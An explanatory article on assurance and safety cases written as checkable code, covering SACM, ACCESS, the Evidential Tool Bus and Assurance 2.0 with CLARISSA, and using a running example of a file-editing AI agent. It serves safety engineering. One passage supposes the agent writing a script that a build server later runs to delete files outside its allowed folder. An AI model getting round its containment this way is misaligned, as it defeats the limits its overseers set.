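# Executable safety arguments for AI systems: writing assurance cases as code that checks its own claims

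## What a safety argument is and what a machine could check in it

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a given setting. When that property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, usually as long documents that a regulator reads and judges. Since about 2024, the companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to adopt the practice. But AI systems change much faster than reactors, and a document that took months to write can be out of date within a week. One response is an executable safety argument, which stores some of the case as code so that a program can recheck its structure, reasoning or evidence after each change and return pass or fail.

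### Where safety cases came from

Early safety laws specified exactly what people had to build. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required at least two outlets for every seam. Such a rule guards against a repeat of the same accident but does little to prevent new kinds. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, sees this weakness growing as systems become more complex and less like their predecessors.

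The British nuclear industry took another route. It began writing safety cases for its designs after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens gave the approach a general basis by arguing that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended goal-based safety cases for the offshore industry. Within a decade, reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%. The railways adopted safety cases after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues,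 2025).

Civil aviation has been slower to adopt assurance cases. Its software guidelines, DO-178C, list 71 objectives for the most critical code without explicitly stating the rationale for them. Since 2011, the guidelines have allowed developers to justify an alternative method with an assurance case.

The first nuclear safety cases were narratives about a design. In the late 1970s, British engineers were considering an American reactor whose shutdown system relied on computers, and they found no good way to fit computers into a narrative. They began to require an explicit argument that explained how the evidence met the safety goals. Most arguments were still written as prose, and reviewers had to extract them using notes and cross-references, so during the 1990s engineers started to draw the argument as a diagram.

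Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that critics are right about the lack of robust evidence that safety cases work. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 warned that writing a safety case can become paperwork that does little for safety.

### Claims, argument steps, evidence and defeaters

Consider an AI agent that edits files in a software project. A language model decides what to do and calls tools, which are ordinary programs that read and write the files. The developer wants to show that the agent leaves the rest of the machine alone. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the ways to attack AI agents, gives "never delete outside a jailed path" as an example of a safety property for such a system. It suggests treating the model as an untrusted proposer and leaving enforcement to predictable code around it. A small case along those lines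 has five nodes and one argument step:

```
C1  The agent never deletes or changes a file outside the project folder.
 |
 |  Step: the agent reaches the disk only through its tools,
 |        so argue tool by tool.
 |
 +-- C2  The edit tool refuses every path outside the project folder.
 |    +-- E1  Test report: 10,000 generated outside paths, all refused.
 |
 +-- C3  No other tool can delete or change files.
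      +-- E2  Configuration check: every other tool is read-only.
```

C1, C2 and C3 are claims, which are statements about the system or its environment that are either true or false. An argument step is the reasoning from sub-claims or evidence to a higher claim. Evidence is a test result, proof, measurement or review that someone offers to support a claim.

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a step or a piece of evidence. One defeater for C2 is that the project folder can contain a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) that leads outside the folder. If the paths behind E1 include no such links, E1 does not remove that doubt. Rushby likens defeaters to hazards. A reviewer can search an argument for defeaters step by step, as an engineer searches a plant design for ways it could fail.

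Two notations for such trees are widely used. The British firm Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence, or CAE, which has separate nodes for claims, arguments and evidence. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* lets an author leave out the argument node where readers will find the step obvious. Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. It has "goals" in rectangles for claims, "strategies" in parallelograms for argument steps and "solutions" in circles for references to evidence. It also has an oval for assumptions, which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines as intentionally unsubstantiated statements. "The agent reaches the disk only through its tools" would go in such an oval, since nothing in the tree supports it. Rushby finds that the notations differ mainly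 in emphasis, with CAE authors writing more about why each step holds and GSN authors relying more on the overall structure. Many software tools exchange cases through the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, or SACM, a standard data model from the Object Management Group.

### Why frontier AI developers took up the idea

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, already publish safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that name dangerous capabilities and the precautions each one requires. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that each system also needs its own safety case, explaining why following the framework keeps that system's risk acceptable. Writing out the argument helps developers and outsiders spot gaps in a risk assessment. It also leaves the developer free to choose tests and safeguards that suit the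 system, which matters because fixed rules would soon be out of date.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, began work on safety cases in 2024. It believed that the models of the time lacked the capabilities for certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so a developer could base a safety argument on tests of what a model was unable to do. Much more capable models might need different arguments, which AISI wanted to sketch in advance. Anthropic's plans for its higher safety level ASL-4 already included "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind's framework already had a mitigation level called "safety case with red team validation", in which a red team is a group that tries to break the safety measures. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, AISI researchers Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledge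 that they cannot yet write full and correct cases for frontier systems, and that they do not know how to specify the top-level claim or quantify confidence in an argument.

Specialists from older industries object instead that frontier safety cases mostly justify a single deployment decision, after the developer has finished the model (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the case for its safety. In their tradition, a safety case starts with the first design work and ends when the system goes out of service.

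Safety cases often fill several hundred pages, as *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a study of automated review, points out, and keeping them up to date is laborious even for systems that change slowly. Aircraft software at least stays frozen after certification, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI developers fine-tune and retrain the model, refresh its data, reword its prompts and give it new tools. Often an outside supplier maintains the underlying model and may update it without notice. Any of these changes can invalidate evidence from the week before. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) adds that AI agents now produce code, tests and documentation in seconds or minutes, faster than conventional review can handle.

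An author can at least write down when a case expires. The illustrative case in Buhl and Sett's paper includes a safety margin for, among other things, one year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model). It requires a new case once the system has used up that margin, though someone still has to notice when this happens.

### Four checks on the small tree

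A program could check whether the argument in the file-editing agent's case is well formed, whether its conclusions follow from their premises, whether each piece of evidence holds when rerun, and whether the evidence concerns the deployed version. Any one of these checks can fail while the others pass.

A program needs only the nodes and the links between them to check an argument's form. The GSN standard, for instance, forbids a goal from supporting itself, directly or through other goals. Suppose the developer drops E2 and supports C3 with a new claim, C4, that every other tool is read-only. Later, a colleague cites C3 as support for C4. Each claim implies the other, so a logic checker that examines one step at a time finds no fault, and E1 still passes on the right version. But C3 now has no independent support, and only a search for loops in the graph will reveal this. Even a well-formed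 argument can be weak. The international standard *Systems and software engineering* (2022) specifies the terms and top-level structure of assurance cases in its second part, but sets no requirements for the quality of their content.

An argument is logically valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whatever its words refer to. Rushby uses the classic example: all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal. The conclusion still follows when letters replace the words (for every x, p(x) implies q(x); p(a); therefore q(a)), so a theorem prover can check the argument without any information about men or mortality. If the conclusion is changed to "Socrates is dead", the prover reports an error.

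The small tree can fail in the same way. Suppose the developer adds a backup tool that can overwrite files anywhere on the machine but cannot delete them, and rewords C3 to "No other tool can delete files". The graph keeps its shape, and an updated E2 confirms the new wording for the deployed version. But C1 no longer follows, because it covers changes as well as deletions. People do not reliably catch such errors. Rushby cites a study by Greenwell and colleagues that found fallacious reasoning in all three of the published assurance cases it examined, and different reviewers had found different errors.

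A prover can help only where a step is deductive, that is, where true premises guarantee the conclusion. Many safety arguments are inductive, so their premises only make the conclusion likely. Rushby proposes requiring deductive steps between claims and confining all doubt to the bottom of the tree, where evidence supports the lowest claims. Assurance 2.0, a later and stricter method for writing cases, also requires mostly deductive reasoning. In the small tree, the doubt would be between E1 and C2, because 10,000 refused paths do not prove that the tool refuses every path.

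Rerunning E1 requires stating C2 as a property, which is a condition that a program can evaluate and that should hold for every input or run in a stated class. Here the property is that a request to edit any path outside the project folder changes nothing on disk outside that folder. Property-based testing generates many such paths automatically and tries each one. It needs an oracle, also called a verifier, which is the procedure that decides whether a test run passed. For the edit tool, the oracle could compare records of the files outside the folder taken before and after each request.

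Suppose the original test ran under a user account that had no permission to write outside the folder. The operating system blocked every attempt, but the report attributed this to the edit tool. On a machine with ordinary permissions, the same build of the tool overwrites a file in the parent folder. The tree is well formed, its logic is valid and the version number on the report is correct, so only rerunning the test there reveals the fault.

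An oracle can also miss harm. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, each detector verifies only the effects specified for its task. If the test system fails to collect that evidence, the result stays unresolved unless other evidence establishes harm, on the principle that missing evidence cannot establish safety. A checker that returned "pass" whenever it found no damage would break that rule when its logging failed.

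Some papers from 2026 call a test of this kind a safety case. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a testing system called VERA, defines an "executable safety case" as a target violation, a starting state and a program that decides whether the violation occurred. *HazardAuditor* (2026) uses "safety case" for a similar triple in which the program is optional. Each is a single automated test with no argument step or higher claim, and its result could serve as evidence in the small tree, like E1.

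The remaining check is whether the evidence comes from the system that is running. Suppose the test suite runs every night on build 41 of the agent and always passes. On Tuesday the developer deploys build 42, which has a new tool for running shell commands. The argument is still valid and well formed, and every test still passes when rerun on build 41, but the argument and tests don't cover the deployed agent. To catch this, the developer can store an identifier for the model, prompt, tool list and settings with each test result, and have a program compare it with the live system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly recommends that certifications from outside audits name the model version, safety configuration and deployment pathway they rest on, and state which changes require a new evaluation.

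Developers can put such checks into a release gate, an automated check that a new version of a system must pass before deployment. A gate would have stopped build 42. But it runs only at release, so it would not catch a supplier quietly replacing the underlying model afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore also recommends continuous automated monitoring for the parts of a system that change fastest.

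Even a case that passes all four checks can be wrong. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Rushby shows the difference with another syllogism: all men are mortal, Spiderman is a man, therefore Spiderman is mortal. The argument is valid, but a theorem prover does not check whether Spiderman is really a man. In the small tree, the questionable premise is that the agent reaches the disk only through its tools. The agent could write a script inside the project folder, as the rules allow, and a build server could later run the script and delete files elsewhere, yet every node would still pass. A person has to think of this possibility and decide whether an indirect deletion counts as the agent's own.

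## Assurance cases as machine-readable models: SACM and the ACCESS underwater vehicle

To check the file-editing agent's case, a program needs the claims, links and evidence as data, not just as a drawing. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) can store them this way. A metamodel describes which elements a model may contain and how they may connect, much as a database schema does for tables and columns. The Object Management Group (OMG) released the first version of SACM in 2013 and a heavily revised one in 2018. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists version 2.3, from October 2023, as the approved specification and also lists a beta of version 2.4.

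### What SACM stores

An SACM assurance case contains three kinds of package. Argument packages hold the claims and the reasoning that links them. Artefact packages record the evidence, such as test reports and design models, and the people and activities that produced it. Terminology packages hold defined words and phrases.

Every claim has a status. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019), by Wei, Kelly and colleagues, the main contributors to the standard, explains what each status means. An "asserted" claim is supported by evidence or other claims, while a "needsSupport" claim has no support yet. An "assumed" claim is treated as true without evidence, and an "axiomatic" claim is accepted by everyone involved. A "defeated" claim has been refuted by a counter-argument. A claim can also cite a claim in another package and take its truth value from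 it. The maker of a train's on-board equipment can therefore publish a single top-level claim for the track operator to cite and keep the supporting argument private.

The links are also elements. One type joins claims to the higher claim they support, and another joins evidence to a claim. An author can mark a link as a counter-argument, so the model can represent defeaters.

SACM also lets authors link terms in a claim to project data. In the claim "Hazard H1 is sufficiently mitigated", "H1" can point to an entry in the project's hazard log and include a query that fetches it. A claim's text can be written in several languages, including formal ones, so the same claim can contain both an English sentence and a formula. Any element can also have a constraint, a rule written in ordinary language or code. Wei and Kelly's team describe constraints as instructions for filling in templates, but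 constraints were later used to hold checks.

OMG designed SACM to support GSN, and most GSN elements convert directly:

| In a GSN diagram | In SACM | In the file-editing agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Claim, "asserted" | C2: the edit tool refuses every outside path |
| Goal marked "undeveloped" | Claim, "needsSupport" | C3, if the developer deletes E2 |
| Solution | Reference to an artefact | E1: the test report |
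| Assumption | Claim, "assumed" | The agent reaches the disk only through its tools |
| Strategy | Note attached to an inference link | Argue tool by tool |

The strategy is the awkward element to convert because in GSN it is a box between the upper goal and the lower ones, while in SACM the reasoning is a comment on the link between them. A converter has to join the goal above the box to the goals below it with one link and attach the strategy's text to that link.

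A 2018 survey cited by Wei and Kelly's team covered two decades of assurance case tools. Of these, 32 supported GSN, but most produced pictures instead of models. The tools that built models, such as NASA's AdvoCATE, each defined their own version of GSN, so files from one tool could be hard to read in another.

### What a structural checker can report

Once the case is in this form, a short program can search it for several kinds of fault:

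- **An unsupported claim.** Its status is "needsSupport", or its status is "asserted" but no link leads to it.
- **A circular argument.** Claims support each other in a loop, as C3 and C4 did in the earlier example.
- **A forbidden connection.** GSN does not allow a solution directly beneath a strategy, for example, though some developers draw one.
- **An unfilled template.** A claim still contains a placeholder such as "System X".
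- **A broken citation.** The cited claim no longer exists.
- **A missing artefact.** The case refers to a report that is not at the recorded location.

The last check depends on the tool, because SACM does not specify how a case should refer to outside files. Wei and colleagues warn that using their editor does not guarantee a compelling case.

### ACCESS: one claim from node to verdict

ACCESS, short for Assurance Case Centric Engineering of Safety-critical Systems, connects the nodes to the engineering files behind them. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) present it in *ACCESS* as a seven-step method in which engineers start the case alongside the first design work and refine both together. Their tool, ACME, keeps a record for each artefact with its file type, its location and usually a query. When someone evaluates the case, ACME runs the queries and marks the records that fail. If the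 artefact is a mathematical proof, ACME sends it to the proof assistant Isabelle, which checks each step. (ACME can also translate the whole argument into Isabelle's language.)

The main case study is an underwater vehicle that does maintenance work in an enclosed pond. It could hit something, or splash people and equipment at the edge. A software component called the Last Response Engine sits between the operator and the autopilot, and slows the vehicle or steers it away when an obstacle is near. The engine relies on the vehicle's sensors, so the assurance case includes a claim that they are reliable enough to give accurate readings.

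The evidence for this claim is a hardware failure analysis. The published part is a spreadsheet for the power supply of the proximity sensor, with a row for each way a component can fail. It gives each component's failure rate, in failures per billion hours, and the part of that rate that would violate a safety goal without any safety mechanism catching it. The query reads the spreadsheet and computes a standard measure called the single-point fault metric. In slightly simplified form:

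```
for each row:
    if SafetyRelated is "Yes":        total    += FailureRate
    if SafetyGoalViolation is "Yes":  uncaught += SPF_RF
return (1 - uncaught / total) > 0.9
```

The safety-related parts are a diode (10), two capacitors (2 each), an inductor (15) and a microcontroller (100), which add up to 129. The uncaught dangerous failures are 3 for the diode, 4.5 for the inductor and 1 for the microcontroller, whose error correction catches 99% of its memory faults. The metric is 1 − 8.5/129, or about 0.93. This is above the target of 0.9, so the query returns true and the evidence remains valid.

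Suppose the engineers switch to a cheaper microcontroller with the same failure rate, but whose error correction catches only 90% of faults instead of 99%. The uncaught rate rises from 1 to 10, the metric falls to 0.86, and the next evaluation marks the evidence as failed. But the query reads the uncaught rate from its own column instead of calculating it, so if an engineer changes the 99% figure to 90% and forgets to update that column, the case still passes.

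Someone must also start the evaluation or schedule it. Wei and colleagues list automatic detection of affected claims, using version control, as future work. They tested the marking by planting an error in the proof that the Last Response Engine can never deadlock (reach a state where it can do nothing more). ACME flagged the evidence that relied on that proof.

ACME can keep checking part of the case after deployment. Another claim in the case is that obstacle data stay within a specified range. To check it, ACME's runtime component compares the latest readings with fixed limits every 50 milliseconds, such as an obstacle depth between 0 and 10. A reading outside the limits invalidates that part of the case. The vehicle can then respond, for instance by stopping, but the checker never takes control. The team tested this on simulated data because the vehicle was not ready for operational trials.

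ACCESS is the only project in this section with a measured comparison of working time. Three engineers with similar expertise each built the same two subsystems and their assurance cases. One worked by hand with text documents, another used general modelling tools, and the third used ACME.

| Minutes taken | By hand | Modelling tools | ACME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's power supply unit | 505 | 262 | 87 |
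| Rescue robot's navigation unit | 1,143 | 502 | 105 |

The gap is slightly larger than the comparison shows, because the engineer working by hand could not do the two runtime steps. On the five steps that all three completed for the power supply, that engineer took 505 minutes and the other two took 185 and 83. Most of the time saved was in verification and evaluation, which took 380 minutes by hand and 4 with ACME.

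Only one engineer used each method, though, so it's impossible to separate the effect of the tool from that of the person. The study also recorded time and the number of nodes, but not whether the finished cases were correct. Four minutes is not long to write queries and compare them with the claims.

Speed is unlikely to limit most projects. ACME took 4.1 seconds to evaluate the team's largest real set of models, which had 5,689 elements. It ran out of memory only on an artificial set of more than 500 million elements.

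### Generated claims, a tool bus and notebooks

In ACCESS, people write the claims and then attach queries to them. A doctoral project at the University of York also used queries to generate some of the claims. ETN-SAS (2019), the European training network that hosted the project, described its aim as a move from static cases at design time to executable ones at run time. *Generation and Verification of Executable Assurance Case by Model-based Engineering* (Yan, 2021) calls a case "executable" if a machine can read and check it.

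Suppose every state of a robot's controller that meets one condition must have a transition (a move to another state) that meets a second condition. Yan's program searches the controller's model for states that meet the first condition, writes a claim for each, then looks for the required transition and attaches it as evidence. If an engineer adds another such state, the program adds a claim for it on the next run. Yan concedes that no set of query rules can cover every claim, and that new kinds of claim may need new rules.

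*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) follows up Yan's 2023 thesis, *Assurance Case Generation Using Model-based Engineering and Formal Verification*. It deals with claims that need formal verification. An engineer rewrites each requirement by hand in a fixed sentence pattern. Software then turns the sentence into a formal assertion, checks it with a theorem prover or a model checker (a program that explores the possible behaviours of a model), and records the result as evidence. If the robot's software model changes, the software can repeat these steps without human help.

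In the largest example, the underwater vehicle, generating the assertions and filing the evidence took less than 0.7 seconds. Model checking took roughly 40 seconds for each of eight settings of a mail-delivery robot. The team did not time the manual rewriting, so the labour saved is unknown.

The Evidential Tool Bus (ETB), which Rushby proposed in 2005, treats the argument itself as a program. Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) applied it to a car that parks itself, in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*. They wrote the argument in Datalog, a language of if-then rules. Without their parameters, two of the rules look roughly like this, where ":-" means "if":

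```
safe_components :- safe_perception, safe_planning, safe_steering.
safe_system     :- scenario_testing, security_monitoring, runtime_enforcement.
```

To establish a claim, ETB works through the conditions on the right. Some lead to further rules, and others start a tool through a small program called a wrapper. Each organisation can run its own tools on its own computers, which suits a car with parts from many suppliers. ETB returns either the full list of established claims or the step that failed.

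After a change, ETB works out which claims depend on the altered input. If the requirements change, it reruns the steps that use them directly. It repeats later steps, such as the one for safe planning, only if those reruns produce different results. This should save computing time, but Sorokin and colleagues report no measurements. People also still had to write and validate the rules.

Both approaches are aimed at safety engineers, but *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes pyAC, a framework for the people who train machine-learning models. It runs in Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine text, code and the code's output. Claims are Python objects, and each can point to "measures" that would support it and "blueprints" that carry out those measures step by step.

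The example uses a set of traffic-sign test images, some of them mislabeled. The blueprint runs an algorithm that flags suspicious labels, and a person checks them and corrects the wrong ones. The notebook records the data and model versions used. The code produces only evidence, so a person then writes a conclusion about how far the result supports the claim, and someone has to reconsider that conclusion after the data changes. The paper reports no user study or time savings.

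### When the sentence and the query differ

SACM does not ensure that the sentence a reviewer reads in a node means the same thing as the query the machine runs to check it. The underwater vehicle's sensor claim is about accurate readings, but its query adds up failure rates in a power supply. A sensor that placed every obstacle two metres too far away would pass if its power supply were perfect. It would usually pass the runtime check too, since most of its readings would still be within the limits. A fuller case could include calibration tests, but a person would have to notice that they were missing.

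Another claim in the same case is that the Last Response Engine switches to a slower "high caution" mode when there is a risk of collision. The evidence is a query on the state machine that describes the engine's behaviour. The published part of the query looks up one transition by name and compares its condition, piece by piece, with the expected text, which requires a speed of at least 0.1 and a distance to the nearest fixed obstacle no greater than a named constant. This part does not check where the transition leads or the value of the constant, so it would still return true if an engineer redirected the transition to a different mode or set the constant to zero. Swapping the two halves of the condition would make the query fail, even though the vehicle would behave exactly as before.

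Formal verification has the same problem. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, a gas-detecting robot must record an obstacle's location within one time unit of detecting it. The formal version requires an odometer event within that time. An odometer measures distance travelled, so the robot could satisfy the assertion without recording where the obstacle is.

Their paint-spraying robot shows a less visible gap. Its high-voltage controller must set the requested voltage to zero when the power supply is switched off. After a power-off signal, the generated assertion permits only further power-off signals or a request for zero volts. But the model checker compares only the sequences of events that can occur, so it can rule out forbidden events but can't check that the request for zero volts ever happens. A controller that ignored the signal and left the old voltage in place would pass, although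 the engineers had listed this failure as a hazard. A separate deadlock check would catch a controller that froze completely, but not one that kept accepting power-off signals and did nothing else.

The published wrapper for the self-parking car never checks the test results. It runs a search for dangerous scenarios, saves the failed tests and recordings of them, and marks the testing claim as established. ETB would count the claim towards "safe_system" even if the search found a scenario in which the car hits a pedestrian. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove individual claims valid and that further failing tests might exist.

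Fixed sentence patterns help a little, because a reviewer can compare two English sentences instead of an English sentence and a formula. This exposes the odometer problem but not the voltage problem, where the pattern reads correctly but is translated wrongly. ACCESS makes part of the doubt explicit, because its claims about the Last Response Engine's behaviour depend on a further claim that engineers have validated the model, for instance by testing the real software. Wei and colleagues left that claim undeveloped, and a structural checker would report the gap.

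## Assurance 2.0 and CLARISSA: an argument translated into a logic program

A structural checker can confirm that an SACM model links two claims to a third, but not that the third follows from them. The link's meaning can also be unclear, and *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) points out that experts still have to judge whether a claim needs all of its sub-claims or only one.

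Robin Bloomfield, a co-founder of Adelard, and John Rushby proposed a stricter method for writing assurance cases in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The method allows only a few kinds of argument step. A claim normally needs all of its sub-claims, and together these should guarantee it. Bloomfield, Rushby and colleagues at Honeywell, Adelard and the University of Texas at Dallas then developed CLARISSA, a set of tools that can translate such a case into a logic program and query it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work.

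### Five kinds of step, each with a side-claim

In most assurance cases, an argument step can have any shape and any kind of justification. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, restrict authors to five "building blocks":

| Block | What it does | In the file-editing agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Replaces a vague claim with a precise one | "The agent is safe to run" becomes C1 |
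| Substitution | Carries a claim over to a related object or property | The source code refuses outside paths, so the installed tool does too |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim over parts, hazards or periods of time | C1 splits into claims about each tool |
| Calculation | Works out one value from others | The agent's error rate follows from the error rates of its tools |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim about the measurement | E1 supports "the edit tool refused all 10,000 generated paths" |

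A step usually also has a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the sub-claims really do establish the claim above them. Logically, it is one more premise:

```
(side-claim AND sub-claim 1 AND ... AND sub-claim n)  implies  parent claim
```

For the step below C1, the side-claim would be that the agent reaches the disk only through its tools and that C2 and C3 cover every tool. The author must support this with evidence or mark it as an assumption, and a reviewer can challenge it separately. If a step divides a claim by hazard, the side-claim must state that the list of hazards is complete and that the argument also considers them in combination.

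In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) treat an inductive step as one with a missing premise. They prefer an explicit node that reads "something missing here" to a step labelled "inductive", because the node shows where the doubt is. But they accept that some steps will have to stay inductive.

Evidence normally enters the argument in two steps. The first supports a claim about what someone measured, such as the 10,000 refusals. The second turns this into a claim about what the measurement means, such as C2. Bloomfield and Rushby use an example from the Second World War to show how the second step can go wrong. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in planes that had returned from combat, and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. This seemed to favour armour for the fuselage, but the counts came only from planes that had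 survived, so they showed where a plane could be hit and still get home. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended armour for the parts with fewer holes, such as the engine.

### Theories, defeaters and residual doubts

Many cases need the same sub-arguments, for instance about what a type of software test can establish. Assurance 2.0 stores these as "theories", which are reusable sub-cases with blanks to fill in. *CLARISSA* (Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2023) gives a theory for static analysis, which examines code without running it. The theory's top claim is that tool T guarantees that code C has property P in environment E, and the theory lists the evidence its users must supply. Specialists could assess a theory once, and later authors would only have to show that it fits their system. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that standards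 bodies should publish theories instead of guidelines. Theories would supply the rationale that aviation's DO-178C leaves out.

The method aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. Developers stop working on a case when they reach this level of confidence. They do not need to be certain, but they must look for defeaters and either answer them or explain why they do not matter.

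CLARISSA tracks the effect of defeaters by marking each claim as true, false or unsupported. Suppose a reviewer attaches the earlier doubt about symbolic links to C2. Until someone answers it, C2 is unsupported, and so is C1. If the developer adds symbolic links to the test and the tool refuses them all, the new evidence refutes the defeater and both claims are marked true again. If the test confirms the defeater, C2 stays unsupported rather than false, because a defeater may show only that the argument for a claim is bad.

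An ordinary step never passes "false" upwards either. If C2 were false, C1 could still be true, because something else, such as the operating system's permissions, might protect the outside files. To argue by refutation, an author can mark a defeater as the exact negation of a claim, so that refuting the defeater establishes the claim.

Defeaters that nobody can fully answer may remain as residual doubts if the risk is small enough. Their number also matters. When a static analyser cannot decide whether some lines of code are safe, people have to review them and may make mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten such cases might be acceptable, but not a hundred.

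### From a diagram to a program

The main published example is an assurance case for ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot, on surveillance flights inside a fixed boundary. The top claim, C29, is that the software is fit for purpose in its intended environment. This rests on C30, the claim that the software has three "overarching properties": its specified behaviour is what people want, the software matches the specification, and it has no unacceptable side effects.

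Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, describe the translation. For each node, the author keeps the English sentence and also records an object, a property and an environment. For C29 these are the ArduCopter software, "fit for purpose" and the intended environment. (A language model can suggest the entries.) A plug-in for Adelard's case editor then exports the whole case as facts and if-then rules. With shorter names and without the descriptions, the rule for C29 looks like this, where ":-" again means "if" and a comma means "and":

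```
node(c29, software, fit_for_purpose, env) :-
    node(c30, software, has_overarching_properties, env),
    side(s30, overarching_properties, explored_as_means_of_compliance, env),
    claim(software, fit_for_purpose, env).
```

If a reviewer has attached a defeater to the node, the rule gains a further condition that the defeater is false.

The program runs on s(CASP), a solver for answer set programming, which is a kind of logic programming that can handle exceptions and incomplete information. s(CASP) starts from a query and works backwards through the rules that could establish it, much as the Evidential Tool Bus does with Datalog. It then prints the reasoning behind its answer as a tree that people can read.

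The rule for C29 exists only because someone drew an arrow from C30 to C29. The solver can confirm that C29 follows once the rule is in the program, but it cannot check whether the rule is right. The last condition adds no protection, because by default the exporter also adds that claim to the program as a fact. The side-claim S30, as formalised, states only that people have explored the overarching properties as a means of compliance. People can explore an approach and then reject it, so S30 does not make the step deductive, yet s(CASP) accepts the step.

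The small tree's backup tool, which could overwrite outside files, would also pass. The exporter would still turn the step below C1 into a rule, and the solver would derive C1. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this limit. In their method, an argument is valid if its graph is connected and complete, and people must judge whether each step is sound.

### What the solver looked for and what it returned

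The translation is more useful for questions that cut across the whole case. Five typical entries look roughly like this, where "?-" introduces a query, X can be any object, and a line that starts with ":-" forbids a combination:

```
?- node(c29, software, fit_for_purpose, env).           % top claim
?- not node(c29, software, fit_for_purpose, env).       % reasons for failure
:- no_vulnerabilities(X), residual_security_risks(X).   % consistency
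?- meets_intent(X), is_correct(X), innocuous(X).        % adequacy
?- assessment(X), not process_complete(X).              % completeness
```

If s(CASP) can derive the top claim, the first query succeeds and the output gives the supporting argument. Otherwise, the second query succeeds and the output lists the unresolved defeaters responsible. Murugesan and colleagues show an example in which the derivation fails.

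A consistency rule lists properties that no object should have at the same time. Some conflicts are obvious, such as "safe" and "hazardous", but others depend on the field, and an expert has to write them down. The solver searches the case for objects that break a rule and reports each violation.

An adequacy rule lists everything that a claim requires. One ArduCopter rule requires all three overarching properties for the same object. In the published demonstration, the query fails, and its negation shows that the case never states that the software is innocuous. A second rule accepts a claim of conformance with DO-178C's testing requirements only if the case also states that tests cover the requirements, that those tests passed and that they exercised enough of the code's structure. A similar rule could expose the faulty backup tool by requiring every tool to have both the "never deletes"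 and "never changes" properties.

A completeness rule checks that every object of a given type has a certain property. In the ArduCopter case, the rule required every assessment to be complete, and s(CASP) found that nobody had recorded the security assessment as complete. The "not" in this query means only that the solver cannot prove the statement, so the assessment may have been finished without anyone recording it.

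Experts have to write these rules, but they can rerun them on every later version of the case. The rules test whether a property appears in the case, so an author can satisfy the DO-178C rule by adding a claim that the tests passed. The solver also treats names as symbols without meaning. Murugesan and colleagues spell one property both "innocuous" and "is_innocuous", which a program would treat as two unrelated properties.

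Some of the published outputs only illustrate what a failure would look like. Murugesan and colleagues do not report how many real faults the queries found in the ArduCopter case, or how many false alarms they raised.

### Weighing a test result

Logic cannot show how strongly a test report supports a claim, so Bloomfield and Rushby use probability at the bottom of the tree. The obvious number is P(C|E), the probability that claim C is true given evidence E. But it can be high just because people already believed the claim. They therefore recommend "confirmation measures", which show how much the evidence itself contributes. One of these, which Kemeny and Oppenheim introduced in 1952, compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false:

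```
            P(E|C) - P(E|not C)
KO(C,E)  =  -------------------
            P(E|C) + P(E|not C)
```

The measure runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the evidence is irrelevant. Suppose a safe edit tool would pass the test of outside paths with probability 0.95 (the test equipment sometimes fails) and an unsafe tool would pass with probability 0.20. The measure is 0.75/1.15, or about 0.65. Now suppose that most unsafe tools fail only on symbolic links, and the test includes no symbolic links. An unsafe tool might then pass with probability 0.90, and the measure would drop to 0.05/1.85, or about 0.03, even though the test report would look the same.

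P(C|E) could hide this. If the developer was already 90% confident in the tool, a pass on the weaker test would raise that to only about 90.5%, which still sounds reassuring. A pass on the stronger test would raise it to about 97.7%.

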